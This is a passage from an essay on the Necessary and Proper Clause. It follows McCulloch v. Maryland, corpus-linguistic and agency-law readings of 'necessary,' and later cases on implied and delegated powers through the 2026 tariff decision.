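The same reasoning explains the exceptions Marshall allowed. A state could tax the bank's land and buildings along with other real property, and it could tax the shares its own citizens held, as it taxed similar property. Local voters would pay those taxes too, so they could be expected to keep them reasonable. The exceptions are harder to reconcile with the claim that a power to tax involves a power to destroy, because a high enough property tax would also close the branch. Marshall's argument about representation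 therefore supports the result better than his more famous argument about destruction.

The Court held the Maryland act void and reversed the judgment, so McCulloch owed nothing.

### Who could still end the bank

The 1819 decision protected the bank only from the states. The power to preserve the bank belonged to Congress, which had created it, and Marshall did not say that the bank had any power to preserve itself. His second corollary condemned a power to destroy only when a "different hand" held it. Congress had let the first bank expire in 1811, and Marshall plainly thought this was a mistake but did not suggest that it had been unlawful.

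The charter Marshall upheld gave the federal government many ways to control or end the bank. It would expire in 1836 unless Congress renewed it. A committee of either house could inspect the bank's books at any time. Under section 23, if a committee reported a violation of the charter or the President had reason to believe one had occurred, the government could ask a federal court to declare the charter forfeit. The bank had some protection in court, since a jury would decide disputed facts and the Supreme Court could review the judgment. It had much less protection against losing the government's deposits. The Secretary of the Treasury could order federal money kept elsewhere and only had to give Congress the reasons, according to the text in FRASER.

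Andrew Jackson, who became President in 1829, used these powers against the bank. According to Hill, Jackson vetoed a renewal of the charter in 1832 and then had the federal deposits moved to state banks, most of them by late 1833. *McCulloch* gave the bank no claim to renewal or to the deposits. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, restricted credit and called in loans, hoping the public would blame Jackson and force him to return the deposits. The plan turned opinion further against the bank, and in April 1834 the House voted not to renew the charter.

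## What "necessary" meant when the Constitution was written

Hamilton and Marshall both said that people often called something "necessary" when they meant only that it was useful. Researchers can check this claim against the writing of the time. If it is right, supporters of the bank needed to show only that it would help Congress tax or borrow. Otherwise, the Necessary and Proper Clause requires more, though perhaps less than Jefferson thought.

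### The claim about ordinary English

Hamilton told Washington that "necessary" often means "no more than needful, requisite, incidental, useful, or conducive to." He explained that people say a government must do something when they mean only that doing it would serve the government's interests. He thought Jefferson was reading the word as if "absolutely" or "indispensably" came before it.

Marshall first took Hamilton's side in *United States v. Fisher* (1805), a case about a law that let the government collect from insolvent debtors before other creditors. He wrote that Congress could use any means that were "in fact conducive to" a granted power. He reasoned that when several methods would work, none of them is indispensable. The Treasury's several ways of paying had raised the same difficulty for Jefferson's definition of "necessary." Calabresi and colleagues note that neither the lawyers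 nor Marshall mentioned *Fisher* in *McCulloch* in 1819.

In *McCulloch*, Marshall wrote that "necessary" frequently means that one thing is "convenient, or useful, or essential to another." He also argued that necessity comes in degrees, since a thing can be necessary, very necessary or absolutely necessary. Article I, Section 10 lets a state tax imports and exports without Congress's consent only where this is "absolutely necessary" for carrying out its inspection laws, and Marshall inferred that "necessary" alone must mean something weaker. Finally, he argued that nobody would add "and proper" to a word that already meant indispensable, because the addition could only soften it.

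The argument from "absolutely necessary" is a good one against Jefferson, because lawyers normally assume that each word in a legal text adds something. But people also use "absolutely" just for emphasis, and even if "necessary" alone is weaker than "absolutely necessary," it could still be much stronger than "convenient." Calabresi and colleagues accept that the argument counts against reading "necessary" as "indispensable." They object that, like most of Marshall's other arguments, it doesn't count against meanings between "indispensable" and "convenient."

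The House debate of 1791 shows how some politicians used the word. Giles, who opposed the bank, said a necessary means was one "without which the end could not be produced." Two of the bank's supporters, Ames and Elias Boudinot of New Jersey, claimed that the bank met that standard. Sedgwick rejected the standard but spoke of "known and usual means," which is closer to Randolph's definition than to Hamilton's. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said that the meaning varied with the subject. If the loose sense was as common as Hamilton said, it is a little surprising that the bank's supporters did not rely on it more, though advocates often try to win on their opponents' terms.

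### The dictionaries

Calabresi and colleagues began their study with Samuel Johnson's dictionary, the most influential of the period. Johnson defined "necessary" as "needful; indispensably requisite," and gave two further senses, one for things that fate compels and one for conclusive arguments. He defined "needful" as "necessary; indispensably requisite." They also cite seven other dictionaries, in editions from 1763 to 1824, and Noah Webster's American dictionary of 1828. None of them gives "useful" or "convenient" as a meaning.

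This is strong evidence against Hamilton and Marshall, but it has two weaknesses. Dictionary-makers of the time, as the study acknowledges, relied heavily on poets, philosophers and theologians, so they could easily have missed a loose everyday sense of the word. The definitions also fit Jefferson's view better than the one Calabresi and his co-authors prefer. They say the best synonyms include "congruent and proportional," but no dictionary they quote defines "necessary" that way either, so they looked up "congruence" and "proportional" separately and argued that the combination came close to the meaning of "necessary."

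### Counting the word's neighbors

The researchers then turned to corpus linguistics, which studies how people used words by searching large collections of texts. They used four American collections: founding-era writing from 1760 to 1799, historical American English from 1810 onward, Google Books, and Supreme Court opinions. They divided the years from 1760 to 1849 into three thirty-year periods and used whichever collections covered each period.

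Their first test relied on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same other words. For each collection, they listed the twenty or so words that most often appeared within three words of "necessary." They made similar lists for "needful" and "requisite," which Maryland's side had offered as synonyms, and for "useful" and "convenient," which Marshall had chosen. They left out Marshall's third synonym, "essential," because it was closer to Maryland's. Then they looked for words that each of these lists shared with the list for "necessary."

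| Neighbors shared with "necessary" | 1760–1789 | 1790–1819 | 1820–1849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needful | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Requisite | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Useful | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Convenient | 2 | 2 | 1 |

"Requisite" is clearly the closest match to "necessary." The two share neighbors such as "indispensably," "supplies" and "defence," whereas "useful" and "necessary" share mostly general words such as "render." The result for "needful" is less consistent. Between 1790 and 1819, which covers both the bank debate and *McCulloch*, it shared fewer neighbors with "necessary" than "useful" did, but the counts are so small that one or two words can change the order.

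The second test concerned Marshall's claim that writers often qualified "necessary" by degree. The researchers counted how often "more," "most" or "very" came directly before each word.

| Share of uses with "more," "most" or "very" | 1760–1789 | 1790–1819 | 1820–1849 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1.73% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| Needful and requisite | 1.66% | 3.07% | 2.15% |
| Convenient and useful | 19.90% | 17.85% | 19.88% |

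Writers qualified "convenient" and "useful" about one time in five, but "necessary" less than one time in fifty. If Marshall meant that people treated necessity as a matter of degree as readily as usefulness, he was wrong. However, the count leaves out "absolutely" and "indispensably," two of the adverbs he mentioned, and "absolutely" is the one that appears in the Constitution. The researchers excluded them on the grounds that they only reinforce a strict meaning. "Absolutely equal," for instance, does not imply that things can be somewhat equal. That is reasonable, but it assumes that "necessary" alone was already strict, which is the point in dispute. "Very necessary" was also rare but not a mistake, so at least some writers thought that necessity had degrees.

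Neither test measures whether "necessary" often had a weaker meaning, which is all Hamilton and Marshall claimed. A word can have a strict sense in most sentences and still have a loose one in many others. A direct check would be to draw several hundred sentences containing "necessary" at random and have readers sort them by meaning, without knowing which answer helped which side. Lawson had searched a database of founding-era documents about two decades earlier and found no use of the word that meant merely convenient or useful, but the study calls that search unscientific.

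Even a much larger sample might not settle how people read a constitution. In *The Corpus and the Critics*, Lee and Mouritsen defend the use of these methods in law and answer several objections, including that researchers often study the wrong community of speakers. Applied here, the objection would be that people may understand "necessary" differently in a grant of power than in a novel or a sermon.

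### The phrase as a whole

In the third and smallest test, Calabresi and colleagues read twelve passages containing the phrase "necessary and proper." Six came from American texts of 1770 to 1786, before the Constitution could influence how people used the phrase. The other six were the phrase's only appearances in the British parliamentary debates of 1803 to 1819. Most of the passages dealt with serious subjects, such as planting a spy, setting up courts and removing a judge, and the researchers concluded that the phrase did not mean anything close to "convenient."

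That seems right for most of the passages, but in several of them "necessary" doesn't mean "indispensable" either. In 1778 Washington told a general that Lord Stirling, who was on the spot, would be a better judge of the "necessary and proper dispositions to be made," which left the choice of arrangements to Stirling. A speaker in Parliament in 1808 wanted ministers to spend a sum as they found "necessary and proper." The researchers thought one passage, from a sermon on eternal punishment, might count against them, but it supports them better than they suggest, because the preacher goes on to say that no other means would be powerful enough.

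*The Origins of "Necessary and Proper" (Part II)* (Mikhail 2014) reports about 252 uses of the phrase and its close variants in the papers of six leading founders, including about 88 from before the Constitutional Convention. It concludes that the phrase was ordinary English that any educated person would have understood, rather than a legal term. In 1784 Washington asked Randolph, then his personal attorney, to do whatever "shall appear necessary & proper in my behalf." Hamilton's 1784 constitution for the Bank of New York let the directors request whatever laws against counterfeiting they judged "necessary and proper" for the stockholders' security.

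These examples are consistent with a broad choice of means, but much of that breadth comes from the words around "necessary and proper." Washington wrote "shall appear" and Hamilton wrote "as they shall judge," while the Constitution refers only to laws that "shall be" necessary and proper. Another of Mikhail's examples suggests that "necessary and proper" meant something stronger than "convenient." Robert Morris, who ran the Confederation's finances, told two bank directors in 1782 that weekly or monthly accounts "might do very well at present" but that daily ones might later be "necessary and proper."

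Words can also mean something different together than they do separately. Bray's *"Necessary AND Proper" and "Cruel AND Unusual"*, an article on figures of speech in the Constitution, treats "necessary and proper" as a hendiadys, two words joined by "and" that express one idea, as in "nice and fat." On this reading, "necessary" requires a close relationship between a law and the power it carries out, and "proper" indicates that "necessary" is not meant in its strictest sense. This supports Marshall's second argument, though a close relationship sounds more like Madison's test than Hamilton's.

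Calabresi and his co-authors doubt that lawyers would put a literary figure in a legal document, and they note that the Constitution uses each word separately elsewhere. Bray, in *Is "Necessary and Proper" a Hendiadys?*, answers that American law is full of such pairs, including "arbitrary and capricious," and that every word in a hendiadys appears alone somewhere. His answers show that the reading is possible, but showing that people in 1787 actually read the phrase this way would require examining many more than twelve examples.

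### Mikhail's case for broad powers

Mikhail is also one of the main defenders of the broad view of federal power that he traces to Hamilton and Marshall. His *Implied Powers and the Necessary and Proper Clause* (2014) starts from who wrote the clause and does not rest that view on the dictionary sense of "necessary." He credits John Rutledge of South Carolina with the first part, about carrying out the "foregoing Powers." James Wilson of Pennsylvania, who had defended implied national powers in a 1785 essay on the Bank of North America, added "all other Powers vested by this Constitution in the Government of the United States." Mikhail argues that these words would be pointless unless the government as a whole had some powers that the Constitution did not list.

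*The Constitution and the Philosophy of Language* (Mikhail, 2015) develops the argument with the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what a sentence strictly implies and what people normally infer from it. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have" without contradiction. Similarly, a list of powers suggests that there are no others, but the drafters could cancel that suggestion, and Mikhail thinks Wilson did so with "all other Powers." He combines this with the legal principle that a corporation has the power to fulfill its purposes, and infers an implied power to promote the general welfare.

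If Mikhail is right, Calabresi and his co-authors could win the argument about "necessary" and Congress would still have very broad powers. He explains well why a careful lawyer would have written "all other Powers," but the phrase may have been meant only to let Congress carry out duties that the Constitution gives to the United States as a whole, such as guaranteeing each state a republican form of government. Wilson's aims are also weak evidence of what the ratifiers understood, since the Constitution's supporters told them that the clause added nothing. Mikhail himself asks how representative Wilson was, and in the 2015 article he sets aside the familiar objections to make the best initial case.

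Mikhail's theory also goes further than Marshall's argument. Marshall argued about the means of using the enumerated powers, while Mikhail adds to the ends the government may pursue. Mikhail also thinks Wilson added "and proper" mainly so that judges could strike down laws that violated natural rights. If so, "proper" was a separate limit, as Randolph had suspected, and Marshall was wrong to treat it as a sign that "necessary" had a loose meaning.

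### What a stricter reading would change

Calabresi and colleagues conclude that "necessary" meant something considerably stronger than "convenient." The evidence supports them, though, as they put it, not beyond a reasonable doubt. They decline to conclude that Jefferson was right. They write that ordinary usage alone might favor him, but that in documents appointing agents the word also covered powers that customarily came with the main one. Testing Marshall's claim against ordinary usage was fair because he appealed to it. But their preference for Madison's position depends on legal usage, which their searches did not examine.

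Calabresi and Lawson would instead use the "congruence and proportionality" test from *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), in which the Supreme Court compared the injury Congress wants to prevent or remedy with the means it adopts. Applied to the Necessary and Proper Clause, the test would require a law to fit the listed power it serves and not go far beyond what that power calls for. It would presumably rule out confiscating a farm over a late tax payment, a case that Marshall's test left uncertain.

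When they applied the test to leading cases, the national bank passed, apart from its monopoly of the government's banking. So did paper money, the federal minimum wage and the ban on racial discrimination in hotels. They found two clear candidates for a different result. One was *Perez v. United States* (1971), in which the Court upheld a federal law against loan sharking, which usually takes place within one state. The justification linked loan sharks to local organized crime, local organized crime to national organized crime, and national organized crime to interstate commerce, much like the chains of reasoning Madison had warned about.

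The other was *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). To raise the price of wheat, the government had limited a farmer named Filburn to 11.1 acres. He sowed 23, and the government fined him $117.11. The Court upheld the fine even assuming he would never sell the extra wheat, because farmers who eat their own wheat buy less of it. Calabresi and Lawson object that the same reasoning would let Congress regulate home cooking, since it competes with restaurants.

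Their objection is serious, but it is more about how much of ordinary life Congress could control by this reasoning than about whether the means fit the end. They agree that courts should consider the effect of all home-grown wheat together, and the Court found that this had a substantial influence on the price, so limiting it may have been quite a good way to raise the price. A stricter definition of "necessary" does not directly address their main concern.

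The bank shows how much room for judgment Calabresi and Lawson's test leaves. They think the bank had the "definite" connection to federal powers that Madison asked for in 1819, but Madison told the House in 1791 that the connection was too remote.

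## Whether some means are too important to be implied

Madison argued that the power to charter a corporation, and so to create a new legal person, was too important to be implied. This argument did not depend on the meaning of "necessary." Under his rule, Congress could not use so important a means without an express grant, even if it was indispensable to a listed power.

Hamilton replied that incorporation was only a "quality, capacity, or mean to an end." In his example, when merchants form a trading company, the trade is the end and pooling their money is the main means. A charter gives their association a quality that lets them trade more safely and conveniently. He also thought people exaggerated the importance of the power to incorporate, since Roman law had let people form a corporation simply by associating.

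The Roman example does not help much, because American investors in 1791 generally needed an act of a legislature to incorporate. The point about qualities is better, but a quality can matter more than the thing that has it. A letter of marque, for example, lets the owner of a private ship capture enemy vessels. It adds only a legal quality to a ship that already has guns, yet without it the captain may be a pirate. Granting these letters is plainly a means of making war, and the framers still listed that power separately.

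Marshall accepted that some powers are too great to be implied, but denied that chartering a corporation was one of them, because nobody creates a corporation for its own sake. His examples of a "great substantive and independent power" were making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce. Lawson and Kopel (2011), in *Bad News for Professor Koppelman*, point out that Marshall settled this before he discussed the word "necessary." On their reading, if chartering had been a great power, the bank's usefulness to the Treasury would not have mattered. The order of the opinion supports this reading, as does a newspaper essay Marshall wrote later in 1819 to defend the decision, in which he affirmed that an implied power must be less "worthy" than the listed power it supports.

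### What makes a power great

Marshall's reason does not distinguish a charter from his own examples, taxation and war. Governments levy taxes to pay for things or sometimes to discourage them, but rarely for their own sake. They usually go to war to repel an attack, take territory or protect their trade. If a power used only as a means to something else is not great, then taxation and war are no greater than incorporation, and Congress could have claimed them by implication too.

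Marshall may have meant that a charter has little effect until somebody runs a business under it, whereas a tax takes people's money and a war endangers their lives whatever the purpose. This reading distinguishes an ordinary charter from taxation and war. It works less well for the national bank, whose charter made exceptions to state property law and included a promise that Congress would create no rival for twenty years. Whether granting a charter was a great power would then depend on the charter's terms, which is closer to how Madison argued.

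The fact that the Constitution lists a power might be another sign that the power is great. Madison had pointed out that the framers listed the power to raise armies even though they had already listed the power to declare war. Natelson (2004), in *The Agency Law Origins of the Necessary and Proper Clause*, thinks Madison could have added more examples. Besides the power to regulate commerce, the framers listed powers over bankruptcy, weights and measures, patents and copyrights, and piracy, each of which could be described as a means of regulating commerce. These examples show that the framers did not leave every useful means to inference. But fixing the length of a yard is not a great power in any ordinary sense, so they evidently listed some powers for reasons other than greatness.

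### Worth, custom and need in agency law

Natelson, Lawson and Kopel believe that eighteenth-century lawyers already had a rule for when a power was too important to be implied. Civitas Outlook's *Implied Powers in the Constitution* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form. An agent had an unstated power only if it was less "worthy" (less valuable or significant) than a power the document granted, and was either a customary way of using that granted power or reasonably necessary for using it. Worth was judged relative to the granted power, and even a power of equal worth normally could not be implied.

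The cases Natelson collects give good support to the rule about custom and need. They also show courts becoming more generous to agents. In a 1623 case before the English court of King's Bench, a creditor had authorized a man named Harvey to "demand, receive, and recover" a debt, and Harvey had the debtor arrested. Most of the judges apparently thought he lacked the authority because he could have used another legal procedure, which is very close to Jefferson's test.

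By 1701 an agent who sold goods could give customers credit if that was the custom in his trade. In 1776 the King's Bench heard a merchant's claim against his London agent for insuring a cargo of fruit under a policy that excluded certain partial losses, though two other insurers would have covered them. The agent won because he had acted carefully and in good faith, and the merchant had not told him which insurer to use. If the framers had this law of agency in mind, it counts against Jefferson and in favor of Randolph's "natural means."

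The evidence that importance was a separate requirement is weaker. The judges in these cases considered custom, need and good faith, not how important the agent's act was. Natelson's own 2004 summary of the founding-era doctrine listed only kinds of connection: indispensable acts, acts that prevent serious harm to the task, and choices among methods. To support an importance requirement, Lawson and Kopel rely on a law dictionary that defined an incident as something that follows a "more worthy" thing, and on a 1742 legal digest under which the bailiff of a manor could lease the lord's land but not exchange it.

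The standard illustration, a farm manager who could lease land but not sell it, can't show that importance matters by itself. Selling the farm is neither a customary nor a necessary way of managing it, so the manager would lack the authority regardless of how important a sale was. A better test would be a means that is customary or necessary but also very important.

Lawson and Kopel discuss one such power, the power to take private land for public use, which the Constitution does not list. In 1822 President James Monroe wrote that very few people would agree that the federal government had this power, and for nearly a century the federal government asked states to take land on its behalf. The Supreme Court recognized the federal power in 1876 and, from 1896, based it on the Necessary and Proper Clause. Lawson and Kopel find it plausible that the power is too substantial to be implied, but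 they are willing to accept it because governments have customarily had it.

That exception is hard to reconcile with their rule that a court must ask whether a power is less worthy before it considers custom or need. If custom can justify implying a power as serious as taking someone's land, then importance is only one factor among others. Hamilton could also have used their exception to defend the bank, since he argued that chartering corporations was one of the ordinary means of government.

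### Where the clause came from

The case for applying agency law to Congress depends partly on who wrote the Necessary and Proper Clause and what they were copying. Natelson found similar wording in the forms lawyers used for powers of attorney, the documents that let one person act for another. For example, a form in a 1740 handbook authorized the agent to do all other things "necessary and proper" for carrying out the document. He also cites an early draft of the Constitution in Randolph's handwriting. Under that draft, judges were to treat "all incidents" that a general principle required as part of that principle. Someone crossed this out, and John Rutledge wrote in a right to make all laws necessary to carry out the listed powers.

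Natelson thinks Rutledge was expressing the same idea, and he may be right. But Randolph's words were an instruction to judges, while Rutledge's granted a power to legislate, so the committee may have changed its mind. Siegel instead traces the clause to the convention's resolution about the general interests of the Union, and Mikhail traces it to Wilson's ideas about national power. Mikhail also found that "necessary and proper" was ordinary English, which makes the match with the legal forms weaker evidence.

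Lawson and Kopel answer the argument from the resolution with research by the law professor Kurt Lash. Lash notes that Madison would not have needed to propose a power to grant charters if the list of powers had already covered everything in the resolution. He also found that the resolution played no part in the public debate over ratification. The second point is stronger than the first, because delegates sometimes proposed powers only to remove doubt, and Madison may have been doing so.

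Randolph's own statements only partly support the agency account. He had helped draft the clause, and in 1791 he told Washington that to be necessary was to be incidental. But in a speech to Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, which Natelson quotes, he said that supporters who confined the clause to incidental powers were reading it too narrowly. He thought its opponents read it far too broadly, and he feared that its ambiguity would let federal power grow "by gradual accessions." If the clause was a familiar piece of agency law, one of its drafters should have found it less ambiguous.

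Madison's rule can stand without this history, since people have reason to put important grants in writing whatever form they are copying. But applying it to Congress today would have large effects. Calabresi and Lawson changed few results when they tightened only the meaning of "necessary." Civitas Outlook also requires that an implied power be less important than the power it serves, and it rejects the reasoning of *Wickard*, the case about home-grown wheat, and of two earlier decisions that let Congress regulate labor in manufacturing. On this view, regulating farms and factories is too significant to be a means of regulating trade, however closely the subjects are connected.

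### The health insurance mandate

The distinction between great and incidental powers mattered again in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. It also stopped insurers from turning away sick people or charging them more. Without the mandate, healthy people could have waited until they fell ill to buy insurance, and premiums would have risen. The government therefore defended the mandate as a necessary part of regulating the insurance market.

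Lawson and Kopel had argued the year before that this was irrelevant. In their view, a power to make people buy a product is at least as worthy as a power to regulate what insurers charge. They noted that the Constitution lists the power to make people pay the government, through taxes. It would be odd if the framers had listed that power but only implied a power to make people pay each other. In 1792 Congress did order militiamen to provide their own weapons, but it had an express power to arm the militia.

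Chief Justice John Roberts reached a similar conclusion. Even if the mandate was necessary, he held, it was not "proper." Earlier laws that the Court had upheld under the clause served a granted power over people whom Congress could already reach, such as dangerous prisoners in federal custody. The mandate would bring people into the insurance market so that Congress could regulate them there. Roberts quoted Marshall's phrase about great powers and wrote that the clause did not license any such power. Four dissenting justices agreed that Congress could not impose the mandate under its commerce power and this clause. But Roberts and the other four justices upheld the penalty as a tax, accepting an argument that no federal court had accepted when Lawson and Kopel wrote.

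Roberts gave a more definite reason than comparative worth. He objected that the health insurance mandate let Congress create the conditions for using its own power. Madison had made nearly the same complaint about the bank, whose supporters wanted Congress to create a lender so that it could borrow. But nobody had to buy shares in the bank. Compulsion therefore seems to be part of what made the mandate a great power, although Congress also compels people to serve on juries, and few would call that a great power.

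Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked in her separate opinion how a judge was to tell an independent power from a derivative one. She thought Roberts had in effect told lower courts that they would know it when they saw it. Her criticism of the general distinction is fair, but it applies less to his specific objection, since a court can often tell whether a law regulates people in a market or orders them to enter it.

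### The babysitter's trip

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a federal statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules during a national emergency. The Secretary had used it to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, and the Court held that the statute did not authorize the cancellation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and explained why with the more everyday example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun.

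The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on the rides and a night in a hotel. The children presumably have fun, and the parent never ruled out the trip. But Barrett thought most people would say the babysitter had gone too far, while a visit to the local movie theater would have been fine. The answer could change if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget for the weekend, or if the babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

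Barrett's idea of importance differs from Marshall's. Marshall treated war and taxation as different kinds of power from incorporation, but the trip to the amusement park is the same kind of act as the trip to the movies, since the babysitter pays for entertainment in both cases. The amusement park trip goes too far because of its cost, distance and length, so an agent can exceed an ordinary power merely by using it on a large enough scale. Barrett's version is easier to apply to everyday instructions, but it gives no exact point at which a means becomes too large, because that depends on what the parent and babysitter know about each other.

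### The emergency tariffs

These ideas came together in the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which concerned the powers Congress had granted to the President. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the Act did not authorize tariffs.

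Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax just because taxes can be used to regulate. The Act's long list of things the President may do does not include imposing tariffs or duties. When Congress has let Presidents set tariffs, it has said so and added limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day time limit. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with him on this, counted 99 verb-object combinations in the relevant provision. Apart from the one in dispute, none lets the President raise revenue.

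The government had a good reply, which was that the Act lets the President prohibit imports altogether, so it seems strange that he can't take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that tariffs differ from the listed powers in kind, not degree, because they raise money for the Treasury. If he is right, a power's importance is not the same as its severity. A ban can ruin an importer who could have survived a tariff, yet the tariff is the power Congress has to grant separately.

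Roberts's history suggests why revenue is special. The framers gave Congress alone what Madison called "access to the pockets of the people," and he expected control of money to help the House restrain the other branches. A President who can raise money independently has less need of Congress's consent for anything else. Taxation can thus free an agent from the principal's control, which explains better than Marshall's criterion why it is a great power even though nobody taxes for its own sake. A bank that could lend freely to the President would be worrying for the same reason, so the 1791 charter's limit on loans to the government is significant.

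Six other justices wrote their own opinions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and they disagreed about how much a power's importance should matter. Roberts, Justice Neil Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. They noted that no President had used the Act for tariffs in nearly fifty years, and that the government itself valued trade agreements that relied on the tariffs at up to $15 trillion. Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

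Gorsuch defended the doctrine with agency law, treating Congress as the principal and executive officials as its agents. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), an English court held that an agent authorized to do whatever his principal could do in his own affairs still could not accept certain debts on the principal's behalf, because the document granting his authority did not expressly let him. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine had no authority to borrow on the owners' credit, even in a sudden emergency. The earlier evidence lacked an example like the mine case, in which need alone did not give the manager the power.

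Gorsuch also argued that Barrett's babysitter example supports his view. Roller coasters are fun in the ordinary sense of the word, he said, so common sense about language can't explain why the trip was wrong. He argued that people object because the babysitter is exercising someone else's authority, and that the same trip might have been fine if one parent had left the children with the other. Barrett replied that she had never relied on common sense alone, and that legal conventions about agents are part of the context in which people read an instruction. She objected to requiring an explicit grant every time, because less obvious clues can be enough. A parent's remark about a $2,000 budget might therefore satisfy Barrett but not Gorsuch.

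Gorsuch's best reason for the stricter rule applies more to governments than to private agents such as babysitters. A private owner can withdraw an agent's authority, but if a court reads a statute too broadly, Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take the power back, because the President can veto the repeal. Madison had similarly wanted Congress to hold off on a doubtful charter that its successors could not easily undo. But Barrett had a serious answer to this too. She did not see why judges should make it harder for Congress to grant a power that the Constitution allows it to grant.

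Natelson (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Take on the Major Questions Doctrine*, agrees with Gorsuch's conclusion about the doctrine but finds Gorsuch's historical evidence weak. Most of the cases date from decades after the founding, and one of the two earlier ones concerned a corporation, whose officers had no implied authority at the time. Natelson would instead derive the doctrine from the older rule. An extraordinary power can't be incidental, he argues, because it is either as important as the powers expressly granted or neither customary nor necessary for using them. He also reads the mine case as a decision about what was usual and necessary in running a mine.

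Natelson nevertheless thinks the Court misread the tariff statute. He argues that before the Revolution, Americans classed tariffs that both regulated trade and raised money as regulations of trade, not as taxes. If so, Congress had named the power the President used, and a rule against implying important means would not apply. Natelson would have struck down the grant itself, because he does not see how Congress could validly give a President unlimited control of imports whenever the President declares an emergency.

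## Whether the McCulloch test leaves a limit that can be enforced

Within weeks of *McCulloch*, critics in Virginia predicted that Marshall's test would leave Congress without any real limit. The *Richmond Enquirer* printed the opinion on 23 March 1819 and the first attack on it a week later. *John Marshall, McCulloch v. Maryland, and the Southern States' Rights Tradition* (Newmyer, 2000) follows the quarrel through seventeen newspaper essays. William Brockenbrough, a Virginia judge, wrote two as "Amphictyon," and Spencer Roane, the leading judge on the state's highest court, wrote four as "Hampden." Marshall answered anonymously with eleven of his own.

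### The charge that the list had become a general grant

Brockenbrough warned that Congress might next take on internal improvements, education, the promotion of agriculture, poor relief and even religion. None of these is among the powers the Constitution lists, but each could plausibly help Congress carry out one that is. Good roads help troops move, for example, and prosperous farmers pay more tax.

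Roane made the same complaint in terms of agency law, writing that the Court had given "a general letter of attorney to the future legislators of the union." Such a letter, or power of attorney, covers all the principal's affairs, but Roane thought the people had signed a limited one. He accepted that Congress had powers "fairly incidental" to those listed, but he accused Marshall of turning the Necessary and Proper Clause into a grant of additional power.

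This argument holds even if Congress acts in good faith. Congress could sincerely believe that schools strengthen the army and pass a school law for that reason. If Congress may choose any helpful means, it must still justify each law by a listed power, but the list hardly limits the subjects it can regulate.

Roane's solution was much weaker than his criticism of McCulloch. He thought the Constitution was a contract among sovereign states, so the states should decide doubtful cases. But then the same federal law could be valid in Maryland and void in Virginia. Jefferson nevertheless subscribed to "every tittle" of Roane's essays in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Spencer Roane*, while Madison shared Roane's objection to giving Congress an open-ended choice of means.

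The critics also had interests at stake. Madison had vetoed a bill for internal improvements because he thought Congress needed a constitutional amendment first, and *McCulloch* seemed to make such an amendment unnecessary. Newmyer adds that a northern majority with broad implied powers might threaten slavery, though the critics said little about slavery openly in their first attacks on the decision.

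### Marshall's anonymous replies

Marshall agreed that the Constitution gave Congress only limited powers, and quoted his own opinion in support. He denied that the Court had ever accepted an unlimited power "to adopt any means whatever." He wrote that a lawful means had to be one of "the natural, direct, and appropriate means, or the known and usual means," for using a given power.

The newspaper version of the test is narrower than the one in Marshall's opinion. Randolph had used the word "natural" and Madison had used "direct", while Sedgwick had spoken of "known and usual means" when he defended the first bank. Congress would have had less freedom if later judges had followed the newspaper version, but an unsigned essay was not binding on courts, and they followed the opinion.

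Roane had supported his reading with rules that lawyers used for private documents. Marshall replied that a constitution is not "a contract for a single object," whose details the parties could remember and write down. He added that a generous reading does not take one person's rights for another's benefit, since the people gave these powers for their own good. This is a fair reason not to read the Constitution like a deed, but it is a less convincing answer to Roane, who thought that a generous reading took away the people's right to leave a subject to their states.

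Marshall also relied on the Court's promise to strike down laws that used a listed power as a pretext. Newmyer finds it telling that Roane was attacking judicial review, the power that could hold Congress to its limits. But the promise limited Congress only if the Court was willing to keep it. By 1819 the Court had struck down one act of Congress, in 1803, and it did not strike down another until 1857.

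The critics wanted someone else to enforce the limits. Proposals in the 1820s would have made the Senate the final court of appeal in disputes between the states and the federal government, created a new court of state chief justices, or required the Supreme Court to be unanimous in constitutional cases. None became law.

### Jackson's veto

Andrew Jackson turned Marshall's reasoning against the bank when he vetoed the renewal of its charter on 10 July 1832. He argued that each branch must "be guided by its own opinion of the Constitution." *Jackson's Veto of the Bank of the United States Bill* (Finkelman, 1986) explains that Jackson based this on the oath of office, which he read as a promise to support the Constitution as the official understands it. By itself, that argument would let a President disregard *McCulloch*.

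In his other argument, Jackson accepted the decision. Marshall had said that the legislature should judge how necessary a law was. Since a bill normally needs the President's signature, Jackson reasoned that Congress and the President had to decide whether each feature of the charter was necessary and proper. The Court had upheld a national bank but had not decided that the bank needed a monopoly or foreign shareholders, and Jackson concluded that it needed neither.

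This is a reasonable reading of Marshall, who had said only that judges should not measure necessity. No one would judge whether a law was necessary if lawmakers treated a favorable court decision as permission to stop doing so.

Joseph Story, Marshall's colleague on the Court, thought it dangerous to reopen such questions. In *Incidental Powers*, a chapter of his 1833 commentaries on the Constitution, he wrote that every department of the government had repeatedly settled the question of the bank. He feared a Constitution that was only "what the administration of the day may wish it to be." He also thought Congress should decide which powers the bank had, and how many, as long as they were appropriate to its work.

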